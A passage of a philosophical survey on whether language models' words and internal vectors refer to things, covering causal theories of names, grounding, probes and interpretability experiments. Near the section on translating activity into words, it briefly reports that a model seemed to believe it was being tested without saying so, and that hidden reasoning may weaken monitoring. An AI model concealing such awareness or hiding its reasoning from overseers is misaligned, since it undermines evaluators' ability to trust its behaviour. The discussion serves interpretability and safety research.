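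Baggio and Murphy raise two more basic objections. The first is that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds. The history of "democracy" does not lead back to an object, and "here" usually refers to the speaker's location, which a model doesn't obviously have. The second is that models process tokens, which often aren't words. One model splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history of referring to anything. The first objection limits the argument, but the argument still applies to "Napoleon" and "electron". The second is weaker, since printers once set books letter by letter, and the words in those books still referred.

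Baggio and Murphy also hold, following P. F. Strawson, that only people refer, not words. Luke's message and the ants' trail show a reader the same marks, so Baggio and Murphy locate the difference in the mind of the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something. But that suspicion can be wrong. If a fault in Luke's phone had produced the letters at random, a reader who took them for a message would be mistaken about where they came from.

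They end with a compromise. They say that when a model summarises research on electrons, its text is *about* electrons because English has a word for them, but this doesn't mean that the model can refer to electrons. Since the text is about electrons, we can check it for errors. This gives Mandelkern and Linzen much of what they wanted, because a sentence can hardly be false about electrons unless something connects its words to them.

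### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Luke doesn't need to know who Peano was. But they argue that words have meaning only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that Sita has still said something false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. They then argue more generally that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and that speakers' intentions determine which one they are speaking. They also cite Kripke's requirement that speakers who learn a name intend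 to keep its reference.

These intentions can be very modest. Mandelkern and Linzen had already distinguished two kinds. If Luke intends to refer to whoever fits his beliefs about Peano, he will refer to Gödel instead. But he may also have a more modest intention, to use the name as his community does. Even small children seem to have this intention without being able to describe it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have it.

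Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the words of language models cannot refer. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, and the same kind of network can learn from images, proteins or brain scans, so they conclude that a model has no way of registering that its tokens belong to a language. They add that a model's choice of words is partly random. When a person chooses between several ways of answering a question, all of them express what that person believes, but a model may give contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions.

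If they are right, all three sentences about Waterloo are meaningless. We treat them as meaningful by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, which is worthwhile because it often leads us to true beliefs. For example, if a model answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, we think of the animal because the answer would be obviously false if it were about baseball bats.

The argument from ambiguity is not very strong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whatever it means is true only of the vector the model starts with. Mandelkern and Linzen cite evidence that a model's later vectors for an ambiguous word form separate groups for its different senses. The surrounding text usually helps too. "Kim won't eat the kiwi" might be about a bird or a fruit, but in a paragraph about fruit salad it is about the fruit. The general argument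 is harder to answer, because if intentions don't make a model's string of letters a sentence of English, something else must.

### Training in place of intentions

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that training connects a language model's uses of a name to earlier uses, so the name keeps its reference. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and he distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People who already know a name mostly use it automatically, so it keeps its reference as long as they don't intend to change it. When someone learns a name, however, something must ensure that their future uses continue the earlier ones. People can do this by intending to use the name as others do. Training does it for a model by making the model use words as people use them in the training text. Without mental states, a model can't then intend to change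 a name's reference, as someone does in Kripke's example by giving the name "Napoleon" to an aardvark.

If a user tells a model that Napoleon is her pet aardvark, the model will probably use the name for the aardvark during that conversation. This is consistent with Koch's view, because he allows that a chatbot may pick up a name from a user's message, and here the name refers to the aardvark because the user has changed its reference.

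Koch extends his argument to words such as "electron" and "money", which people pass on in much the same way as names. He also adapts Evans's view that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. For a model, that information would be its statistics about the words that surround the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to a similar proposal by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. They argue that if a famous boxer is the main source of a model's statistics about "Muhammad", the name will refer to him even when the model is telling a customer also named Muhammad his credit score. A defender could reply that in this conversation the relevant information comes from the customer's records.

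Green replied to Koch in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. He doubts that models use words exactly as people do, since models learn by building vectors, and a text-trained model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. He also wants an account that covers words like "every" and "if", which don't refer to things.

Green's own account relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which Green explains as uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb, but not knowing that it means "the dog barks". His words would have their usual meaning, and he could say something true without knowing what he was saying. If dust settled on a counter in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the shape. Models have learned grammar well,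 so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have the standard meaning and reference.

Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that he was describing what models do with words, not how they do it. People who can't apologise or give warnings can still use names. He also thinks that Green makes reference too easy. Austin defined a phatic act as uttering words *as* belonging to a certain vocabulary, which Koch takes to require an intention. Someone who coughs and accidentally makes the sound "go" has not uttered the word. Koch also imagines making up a name, "Buguhajorishka", that turns out to belong to someone he has never heard of. He uses the name grammatically, but he is clearly not referring to that person.

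Green could reply that a name Koch has just made up is not part of English, so it has no standard reference. But then he must explain why a model's "Napoleon" is the English name rather than a string that looks like it. The obvious reason is that the model learned it from people who used the name. Knowing grammar can't provide that connection, so Green seems to need to appeal to the same history of use as Koch does.

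### What the designers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also criticizes Koch, arguing that he misunderstands what training does. According to the paper, training uses internet posts only as evidence about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books argue. The paper concludes that models do not join the chains of speakers through which people borrow names. It supports this partly with ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence, although the account is broadly correct.

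The article nevertheless holds that models' words refer, because of what their designers intended. A thermostat has no intentions, but it can display a truth, such as "The temperature is 70.3 F", because someone designed it to. In another example, a father and son both named Samuel share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Similarly, a model's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, which is its function in Millikan's sense. When it outputs that Napoleon won at Waterloo, it fails to perform that function, as a thermostat does when it displays the wrong temperature.

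This explains error well, but such a general intention can't pick out Napoleon, whom the designers may never have thought about. At most, they intended the model's words to refer to whatever people use them to refer to. That intention might satisfy Kripke's condition on the machine's behalf, which would support Koch's conclusion. But reference probably doesn't depend on what the designers intended. Suppose a linguist trains an identical model only to study word frequencies, without caring whether its sentences are true. It would be odd if "Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo" were true when the company's model produced it and meaningless when the linguist's did.

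### Photocopies and random words

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of reference. A word has basic reference if an agent, meaning something with beliefs, desires and intentions, produces it directly. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name has basic reference. In a printed copy of the biography, the name has derivative reference, which it gets from its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. A photocopier has no intentions, but the name on a photocopied page still refers to Shakespeare, even if the page flew into a faulty photocopier by accident.

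Lederman and Mahowald use this distinction to defend what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are like libraries and printing presses, which transmit what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions. Models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, which is an obvious difficulty for this view.

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a simple model that picks single words at random from its training text and copies them. Each word is like a photocopy, so "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare. But if the model happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the whole sentence means nothing, because only chance put the words in that order.

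Next they consider a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with a random name from its training text. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever thought it. The name comes from the training text and the rest from the original sentence, and the program reliably preserves the grammar that joins them. A language model might similarly combine "Napoleon" with words from a sentence about the Duke of Wellington, who won at Waterloo, and produce a false sentence about Napoleon.

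Real models do much more than swap names. Preserving grammar is also not enough for meaning, since grammatical sentences can be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models also preserve intelligibility. People mostly write sentences that others could understand, and training on these sentences makes models produce intelligible ones too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. If people had written exactly the same strings of letters in a language with English grammar but completely different meanings, training on their texts would have produced the same model. That is true, but a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page in that language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. So a process can preserve meaning without responding to it.

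A better objection is that a photocopier leaves the text almost unchanged, while a language model does not. If someone copied out a book by hand with enough mistakes, the result would no longer mean what the book meant. A model changes the text it was trained on far more than a careless copyist would, although its output usually makes sense. Lederman and Mahowald need that intelligibility to make up for the changes, and it is not clear how much a text can change and still have derivative meaning.

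### Invented names

The table applies each position to the three sentences about Waterloo. Some entries are extrapolations, especially in the last column.

| Position | "Napoleon lost" | "Napoleon won" | "Colonel Vessoulin lost an arm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | The reader supplies the meaning | The reader supplies the meaning | The reader supplies the meaning |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Meaningful, but relations among concepts don't fix whom it is about | Meaningful, with the same gap | Meaningful without a referent |
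| Mandelkern and Linzen | True, if the model belongs to our community of speakers | False, on the same condition | The name has no history leading to anyone |
| Ostertag | True only if models can intend to refer, or borrowing a name needs no deference | False only on the same condition | The name refers to nobody |
| Baggio and Murphy | About Napoleon and true, though the model can't refer to him | About Napoleon and false | About Waterloo, but not about any real colonel |
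| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Meaningless, though we treat it as true | Meaningless, though we treat it as false | Meaningless, though we may take it for a report |
| Koch | True | False | Training passed on no referent |
| Green | True | False | English gives the name no referent |
| Designers' intentions | True, as the designers intended | False, so the model has failed | The model has failed, and the name refers to nobody |
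| Bibliotechnism | True, with derivative reference | False, with derivative reference | There is no earlier reference to derive from |

"Vessoulin" has no referent on any position. Even if a real Armand Vessoulin existed, the sentence would not be about him, for the same reason that Koch's "Buguhajorishka" does not refer to its unknown bearer.

The case would be harder if the model had named its colonel Jean Martin. Many real men have had that name, and the training text surely mentions some of them. Koch's conditions don't clearly rule out that the name refers to one of these men, because the model learned it from texts about real people and has no intention of using it differently. We could ask a human writer whether she was repeating something about a particular Jean Martin or making someone up. Because the model has no intentions, we would have to look at which training texts led to the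 sentence. It may be a false statement about one officer if it came mainly from reports about him, but it is probably about nobody if it came from scraps about many officers.

Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a serious problem for bibliotechnism, on which models' words have only derivative reference. A model can invent a name for something that does exist. Suppose someone asks a model to write a computer program and name it, and the model calls it Tarnbell. The name apparently refers to the new program, but nobody used it for that program in the training text, so it has no earlier reference to inherit.

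A bibliotechnist could say that the user names the program by accepting the model's suggestion. Koch thinks a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description, and users could then adopt it. Green allows that a random pattern of dust could acquire a meaning if people began to use it, as they have used constellations to represent bears and ladles. But if the user does the naming, "Tarnbell" refers to nothing until a person adopts it. The model might save the program under that name, and a second model might use the name to find and run the program before any person had read the name.

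Lederman and Mahowald suggest a different solution based on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't have to be conscious or intelligent, and no particular part of it has to correspond to each belief. On this view, if the best explanation of the model's behaviour is that it intended to name the program, it did intend to, and "Tarnbell" has basic reference. Such a model might also intend to use "Napoleon" as other speakers do, which would satisfy Kripke's condition directly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject this solution, because they think having an intention depends on how a system's internal states produce its words, and they argue that a model's states don't produce them in the right way.

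## Whether the internal states of language models refer

People used the name "Napoleon" for two centuries before any language model produced it, so when a model outputs the name, the name may inherit its referent from their use. But nobody has ever used the vectors inside a model to talk about Napoleon, so those vectors can't inherit a referent in this way. If one of them refers to him, it must be because of how the model acquired and uses that vector.

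### From tokens to features

A language model divides a text into tokens and replaces each with a vector, which is the same wherever the token occurs. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers, which change each one based on the surrounding text. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which gets different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

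Each entry in a vector is roughly the activity of one artificial neuron. Most neurons respond to many topics, not to one each as researchers once hoped. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates how combinations of neurons can still distinguish topics. Neurons 1 and 2 might be active together for cats, 1 and 3 for chairs, and 2 and 3 for bread. Such a pattern is called a feature. To find features, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activity from a long list of patterns while using only a few at a time. They then label each pattern based on the texts that activate it. These labels can be misleading. For example, a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

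A probe starts from a label instead. Suppose that the average activity of three neurons on texts about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). To test a new text that produces the activity (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), we multiply the matching entries and add the results:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.70

A text that produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores only 0.15, so it is probably not about cats. Researchers can also train a probe on labelled examples so that its weighted sum estimates a quantity such as a date.

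### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. They apply Harnad's question about symbols to vectors, asking how vectors that a model manipulates only by arithmetic could refer to things in the world, whether or not anyone interprets them. They think much of the confusion arises because researchers use "grounding" for five different relations.

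| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | A symbol for dogs and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and perceptual or motor representations in the same system | The symbol and a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" and "pet" |
| Communicative | The interpretations of two speakers | Two people check that they mean the same dog |
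| Epistemic | A representation and a store of information | The word "dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other four kinds of grounding connect representations to one another, which doesn't explain how any of them refer. An image of a dog, for instance, can't make a word refer to dogs unless the image already represents dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other words.

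Two conditions for referential grounding come from teleosemantics. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state for carrying that information. The system must also use the information.

A text-trained model has no direct contact with Waterloo or with dogs, but the people who wrote its training text did, or they learned from others who did. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the world shapes what people write. For example, writers tend to describe events in the order they happened and to mention together things that occur together. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have said. On this view, a model is connected to things in the same way. This view needs a looser notion of information than Dretske's, since he required certainty and some of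 what people write is false.

The selection condition is harder to satisfy, because the immediate function of a model's states is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can perform a further function by helping with prediction. Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one. Training then makes accurate answers more probable. If the judges prefer "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" to "Napoleon won at Waterloo", training favours internal states that carry information about who lost. These states acquire the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent the battle if they lead the model to say that Napoleon won.

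Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a fairly minor procedure and isn't what makes language models so capable, so it would be odd if it made the difference between states that are about the world and states that are not. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states refer is separate from how capable it is, since a simple animal can have states that refer and a system can produce impressive output without any.

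Schüle raises the more difficult point that fine-tuning, in his view, mostly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were. If so, the state that carries information about Waterloo was there already, and fine-tuning only made the model more likely to act on it. A defender could say that selection can give a function to something it merely preserves. Biologists often explain a trait's present function by what has kept it in a population, even if it first spread for another reason. But then we need to know whether fine-tuning would have removed or changed the state if it had carried no information about the battle. We would have to find this out for each particular state, because it doesn't follow from the general argument.

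Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that training a model to predict text can be enough by itself to make its internal states refer to things in the world. People can report the same battle in many ways, but the battle has only one outcome. A network that forms a variable for the outcome can predict many of these reports without memorising each one, so training should favour such variables. They think this happens only in limited domains, and their best example is a board game.

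On their account, two identical networks can differ in whether their states refer. Suppose someone fills an untrained network with random numbers that happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two networks would give the same answers to every question, but the random one would have no history of selection, so its states would refer to nothing. Like Swampman, it could acquire functions through later training. If this is right, we can't determine whether a vector refers by examining the network alone. We also need to know how the network came to have it.

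### Maps, dates and game boards

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for information about places and dates inside Llama 2, a family of text-trained models. They gave the largest model the names of almost 40,000 places and recorded its activity at the end of each name. They trained a probe to estimate latitude and longitude from this activity, using some of the names, and its fit (R²) on the rest was 0.91. They also tested about 37,500 historical figures, and a probe for the year of death had a fit of 0.84.

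A probe might predict a place's location fairly well by detecting which country the place is in and supplying that country's position from its own training. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. The probe then tended to get the direction of places in the omitted countries right relative to other places, but not their position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map-like arrangement of places, and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

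A network could learn such a map from patterns in text. Newspapers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, and in 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used how often they did so to estimate the positions of American cities. In the same way, Napoleon's name often occurs near the names of his contemporaries and near dates such as 1815. If a probe decodes a date close to 1821 from a model's activity on "Napoleon", the activity carries information about when he died and about which dates occur in texts about him. The probe's output can't show which of these the activity represents, or whether the model uses either.

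Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal state by altering that state and seeing how its predictions change. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network they had trained on the moves of 20 million Othello games. Their probe read the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. They then altered the activity until the probe read a slightly different board. If the network was using this information to predict moves, its predictions should now fit the altered board. On average, the predictions contained 0.12 errors about which moves were legal on that board, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

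Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe because they were looking for black and white discs. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simple weighted sum was enough if they looked instead for "mine" (the discs of whoever moves next) and "yours" (the opponent's). When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in the network's activity, its predictions changed accordingly.

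These experiments are good evidence that a network trained only on sequences can form and use a variable for something hidden, but weaker evidence that the variable refers to something outside the sequences. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so a state can't represent the moves correctly but the board incorrectly. Moreover, a computer program generated the 20 million games without any physical discs, so the network's states could refer only to positions in an abstract game.

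Researchers have intervened similarly on ordinary language models. In 2025 a team at the AI company Anthropic asked one of its models for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features that the team had labelled "Texas" became active, although the question didn't mention Texas, and the model answered Austin. When the team replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the features affect the model's answers in some of the ways we would expect a symbol for Texas to. But a system that tracked only how people write about Texas would also need an internal state with those effects.

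### Colours, smells and movements

Colour is a useful test for text-trained models because people learn about it mainly through vision. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the similarities between several models' vectors for colour words with the similarities people see between the colours. The two partly matched, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models some colour words with numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue in each. The largest models could often choose suitable words for other colours. They could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole colour space, which made it harder to rely on memorised pairs of words and numbers, but not when the researchers assigned the numbers at random.

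The models had evidently learned some of the structure of the colours from text. But they still needed examples to determine which colour went with which word, as we would expect from Newman's objection, so the structure alone didn't connect the words to colours. The models' states for red may still have referred to red before they received the examples, since a blind person's word "red" can refer to red even though she can't pick out red things.

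Text gives models less information about some other kinds of experience. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared people's and language models' ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings covered how pleasant or concrete a thing is, how much people experience it through each sense, and how much they act on it with each part of the body. The models' ratings were closest to people's for qualities that don't depend on the senses or movement, less close for sensory qualities, and least close for movement. Models that had also learned from images gave ratings closer to people's for visual qualities. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), had concluded that learning from language alone produces "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge".

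Xu and colleagues studied the models' answers rather than their internal states. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) studied both. It repeated, with 21 models, two psychological studies in which people list properties of abstract concepts. The models' lists differed greatly and consistently from people's. But the paper also used sparse autoencoders on Gemma, a family of models from Google, and found features related to perception and movement, internal states such as emotions, and social life. The models may therefore have relevant information that they don't use when they list properties.

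Neither study measures reference directly. People who have never smelled sulphur can still talk about its smell, and a model with poor information about kicking could likewise have a state that refers to kicking. But the results are evidence against the idea that models recover everything about the world from text, which some of the more confident claims about their internal maps might suggest.

### Translating activity into words

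By 2026 researchers could read a model's activity without deciding in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy receives a vector from inside the original model and describes it in ordinary language. The other tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close.

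A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information in the vector. But this training does not require the description to be true or even readable, and the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. In tests on three models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nonetheless read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. They checked particular cases by independent methods.

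Another method interprets a state by what it makes the model likely to say. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes to a state in a middle layer affect later activity, averages these effects over many texts, and uses the result to read out the concepts in that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the states into groups and mostly ignores groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. In the Dallas example, "Texas" would be such a step.

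These methods translate a vector into words, so they can't by themselves explain how the vector refers to anything. If the description of a vector includes the word "Napoleon", we have good reason to treat the vector as the model's symbol for whatever "Napoleon" stands for in the model, but we would still have to show that it stands for the emperor.

Whether a model's internal states refer to anything may not matter for many practical purposes. A monitor that inspects a model's internal activity directly can work if a state reliably precedes bad behaviour, even if nobody knows what the state refers to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's researchers have shifted from trying to understand networks' mechanisms completely to work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing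 it down, so reading their written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and use monitors of internal activity.

Sometimes, however, the label given to a state matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe that researchers were testing it but did not say so. The state behind such a finding might represent that a test is going on, or only that the text is of a kind that often occurs in tests. Suppose the state is active when a real user happens to write something that looks like a test, and inactive when researchers design a test that looks like ordinary use. If it represents a test, it is wrong both times, but if it represents a kind of text, it may be right both times.

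### Napoleon or the texts about him

The same question arises about Napoleon. Perhaps a feature that researchers label "Napoleon" represents how people write about him rather than the man himself. Cojocariu defends a general version of this view. He accepts that fires helped cause a model's states, because people who had seen fires wrote about them. But he argues that a state can descend from a cause without being coupled to it. A frog's fly detector is coupled to the fly, because it stops firing when the fly leaves the frog's view. A model's states for fire depend on regularities in text and would stay the same if every fire went out tomorrow.

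Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of words soon changes. "Heavy" and "light" shift because gravity is weaker, and "outside" comes to mean a place where people can't breathe. The model will keep generating advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. He concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world and not with the world itself.

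The example shows that a model can easily become out of date, but it is less clear that an outdated state refers only to text. A settler who slept through the voyage might also plan a walk in the fresh air, and she would be wrong about what is outside. The model's advice is dangerous for the same reason. One could reply that she will notice her mistake when she looks out of the window, whereas the model has to be told. But telling it that it is on Mars would probably be enough to change its advice, without retraining.

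Coupling is also too strong a requirement for thoughts about the past. Napoleon is dead, so nothing done to him now can change what a reader thinks about him. The reader's thoughts depend on books. If the lack of coupling prevented a model's states from referring to Napoleon, it would prevent ours too. Cojocariu could say that people first form connections with things around them and extend these through language, while a model has none to extend. This position is reasonable and close to Harnad's, but it is no longer an objection to indirect causes as such.

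Cojocariu compares a model's states to a photograph of a cat, which preserves the scene's structure but, he thinks, does not refer to the cat. He also compares them to a computer-generated picture that matches no real cat. The photograph helps his case less, because most people would say that it is of the cat that was in front of the camera, not of another cat that looks the same. Its causal history seems to settle this, even if the cat left long ago. The generated picture has no such history with any one cat, but texts about Napoleon do have one with Napoleon.

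His objection to the argument from fine-tuning is stronger. A judge reads the model's answer, compares it with her own beliefs, and prefers it or not. The model receives a number that depends on her reaction. He thinks that the judge's beliefs are grounded in the world and that the model is connected to the world only through them. Training selects the model's internal states for producing text that satisfies people like her.

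We can test whether a language model's internal states refer to things in the world by looking at cases where common beliefs differ from the facts. Many texts wrongly call Napoleon tiny, for example. A model that only predicts text does well by predicting "tiny" in a joke about him and "average" in a careful biography. Training rewards both predictions, so it doesn't favour an internal state that tracks his actual height over one that tracks what each kind of writer says about it.

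In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on 817 questions they had written, which many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The best model answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. We would expect this if larger models were better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor on the same test before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning greatly improved its performance. So fine-tuning does seem to bring a model's answers closer to the facts on questions where people often write false answers, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires.

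Studies of internal states point in a similar direction, though less clearly. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to distinguish true from false statements in Llama 2. They included negative statements because a true sentence saying that a city is not in some country may be unlikely to appear in text. They found that the probes did not simply measure how probable the text was. They could also make the model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by altering its activity along the direction they had found. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in the same year that some other probes for truth failed when they added "not" to the statements. Those probes may have learned something that merely accompanied truth in their training examples.

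Even if a probe for truth works well, Cojocariu can still reply that it may be detecting what careful writers say. The researchers choose statements whose truth they know, usually because reliable people have written about them, so "true" and "what careful writers say" apply to the same statements in the test. To separate the two, we would need a fact that careful writers have got wrong and a model that nevertheless gets it right. This could happen if every biography said Napoleon was tiny, but letters, tailors' bills and doctors' notes in the training text implied that he was of average height. If a state's value followed the combined evidence instead of the biographies, it would be hard to describe the state as tracking what people say about his height, because nobody would have written that he was of average height.

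This would be better evidence than a probe or an intervention could give, but it would not refute the rival view, which could count letters and bills as texts about Napoleon too. The dispute would then be a case of the problem of distance, since texts stand between a model and Napoleon much as retinal images stand between us and a dog. Someone who thinks our visual states are about dogs because their function is to see dogs should be willing to apply the same reasoning here. The function of a model's state depends on what training rewarded. For a model that only predicts text, the rival view is quite plausible, because correctly predicting an error counts as success. It is less plausible after training for accuracy, unless the judges share the error. If they all believe that Napoleon was tiny, training rewards the model for saying so and penalises it for giving his true height.

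Some training no longer depends on judges' opinions, because a computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid and reward the model only if the check succeeds. For internal states about programs and proofs, this answers Cojocariu's point about borrowed standards, but no such check exists for most claims about Napoleon.

### Referential profiles and unfamiliar contents

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) thinks that both sides make reference too simple by treating it as a single link from a word to an object. We can't inspect the link between another person's thought and Napoleon, so we judge that she is talking about him from how she uses the name, whom she distinguishes him from, how she responds to correction and what she goes on to say. Rhee calls the structure that makes this possible a referential profile. It includes descriptions, memories,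 perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes. Through these, what someone says can converge on a particular thing or situation.

According to Rhee, models don't have profiles of the human kind, because they lack memories, bodies and responsibility for what they say. But people's dealings with the world shape how words relate to one another, and training turns these relations into relations among numbers. A model stores the resulting profiles across many neurons, where they overlap with one another, and the context reactivates the relevant parts. This would explain how a model can treat "Paris" as the French capital in one sentence and the town in Texas in another. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, whose source remains human practice.

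Profiles help explain how a model uses a symbol, which a causal chain alone doesn't, but they are less successful at explaining what the symbol refers to. If a model's profile for Peano contained mostly facts about Dedekind, the profile would pick out Dedekind, and Kripke's objection to descriptions would apply again. Rhee wants to extend the causal account rather than replace it, so he can say that the name's history determines whom it refers to, while the profile guides how the model uses it.

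A model's states might also refer to things for which we have no words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what these states represent may not match human concepts, because models' training and conditions for success are so unusual. A model might track some feature of the world that helps with prediction but that people have never had a reason to notice. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the much stronger view that systems like ChatGPT have minds, and they argue that we should be open to minds whose contents, and even whose kinds of mental state, differ radically from ours. We shouldn't expect tests designed for human minds to detect them.

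In the Othello case, researchers looked for black and white discs because people describe the board that way, but "mine" and "yours" described the network's activity more simply. Those concepts are still familiar. A more foreign state might combine several properties that we keep apart, as the total output of two heaters does. Researchers using a probe could easily miss this. If a network stored only the total of the heaters' outputs and the difference between them, a probe could still calculate each heater's output, and researchers might conclude that the network represented each one separately.

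This makes it risky to infer from a successful probe that a model shares our concepts. It also complicates the search for unfamiliar concepts, because a feature we cannot label might represent something we have missed, several unrelated things, or nothing. Different teams have produced different lists of features for the same model, which suggests that some features reflect the method of analysis. To show that a strange feature represents a strange property, we would have to describe the property at least roughly, show that the feature varies with it in new cases, and explain why training would favour a state that tracked it. If we could do all that, we would have some access to the content, even without an ordinary word for it.

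### Adding images and a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving cameras or bodies to language models, which otherwise learn only from text, is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. It isn't necessary if fine-tuning for accuracy can satisfy both of their conditions. To show that it isn't sufficient, they describe systems that receive images or control robots without the right kind of training.

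CLIP is a pair of networks that learns to match pictures with their captions. Its states carry information about dogs, since dogs affect both photographs and captions, but training rewards it only for correct matches. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore doubt that its states refer to dogs. This seems hard to reconcile with their own argument about prediction. A state that tracks dogs would help to match many different pictures and captions, just as a variable for the outcome of a battle would help to predict many different reports. If efficiency can give the battle variable a function that concerns the world, it is unclear why it can't do the same for the state that tracks dogs.

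Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of a robot is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into simple steps and a robot carries them out. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's movements can't give the model's states new functions. By contrast, the engineers behind a later system, RT-2, took a model that already handled images and text and trained it to produce a robot's actions. Training kept states that carried information about the position of a cup because they helped the robot grasp it. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics as a more recent system of this kind. They add that when a model works with separate memories and tools, it is no longer obvious which part of the system has the states that refer.

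Images can also help to show whether a state tracks text or the world. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature in one of their models that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although they had used only text to find the feature. When they made it extremely active, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A state that responds to English and Japanese text and to photographs is unlikely to represent a pattern of wording. Dretske similarly suggested that an animal's internal state is more plausibly about a distant thing if the animal has several ways of detecting that thing.

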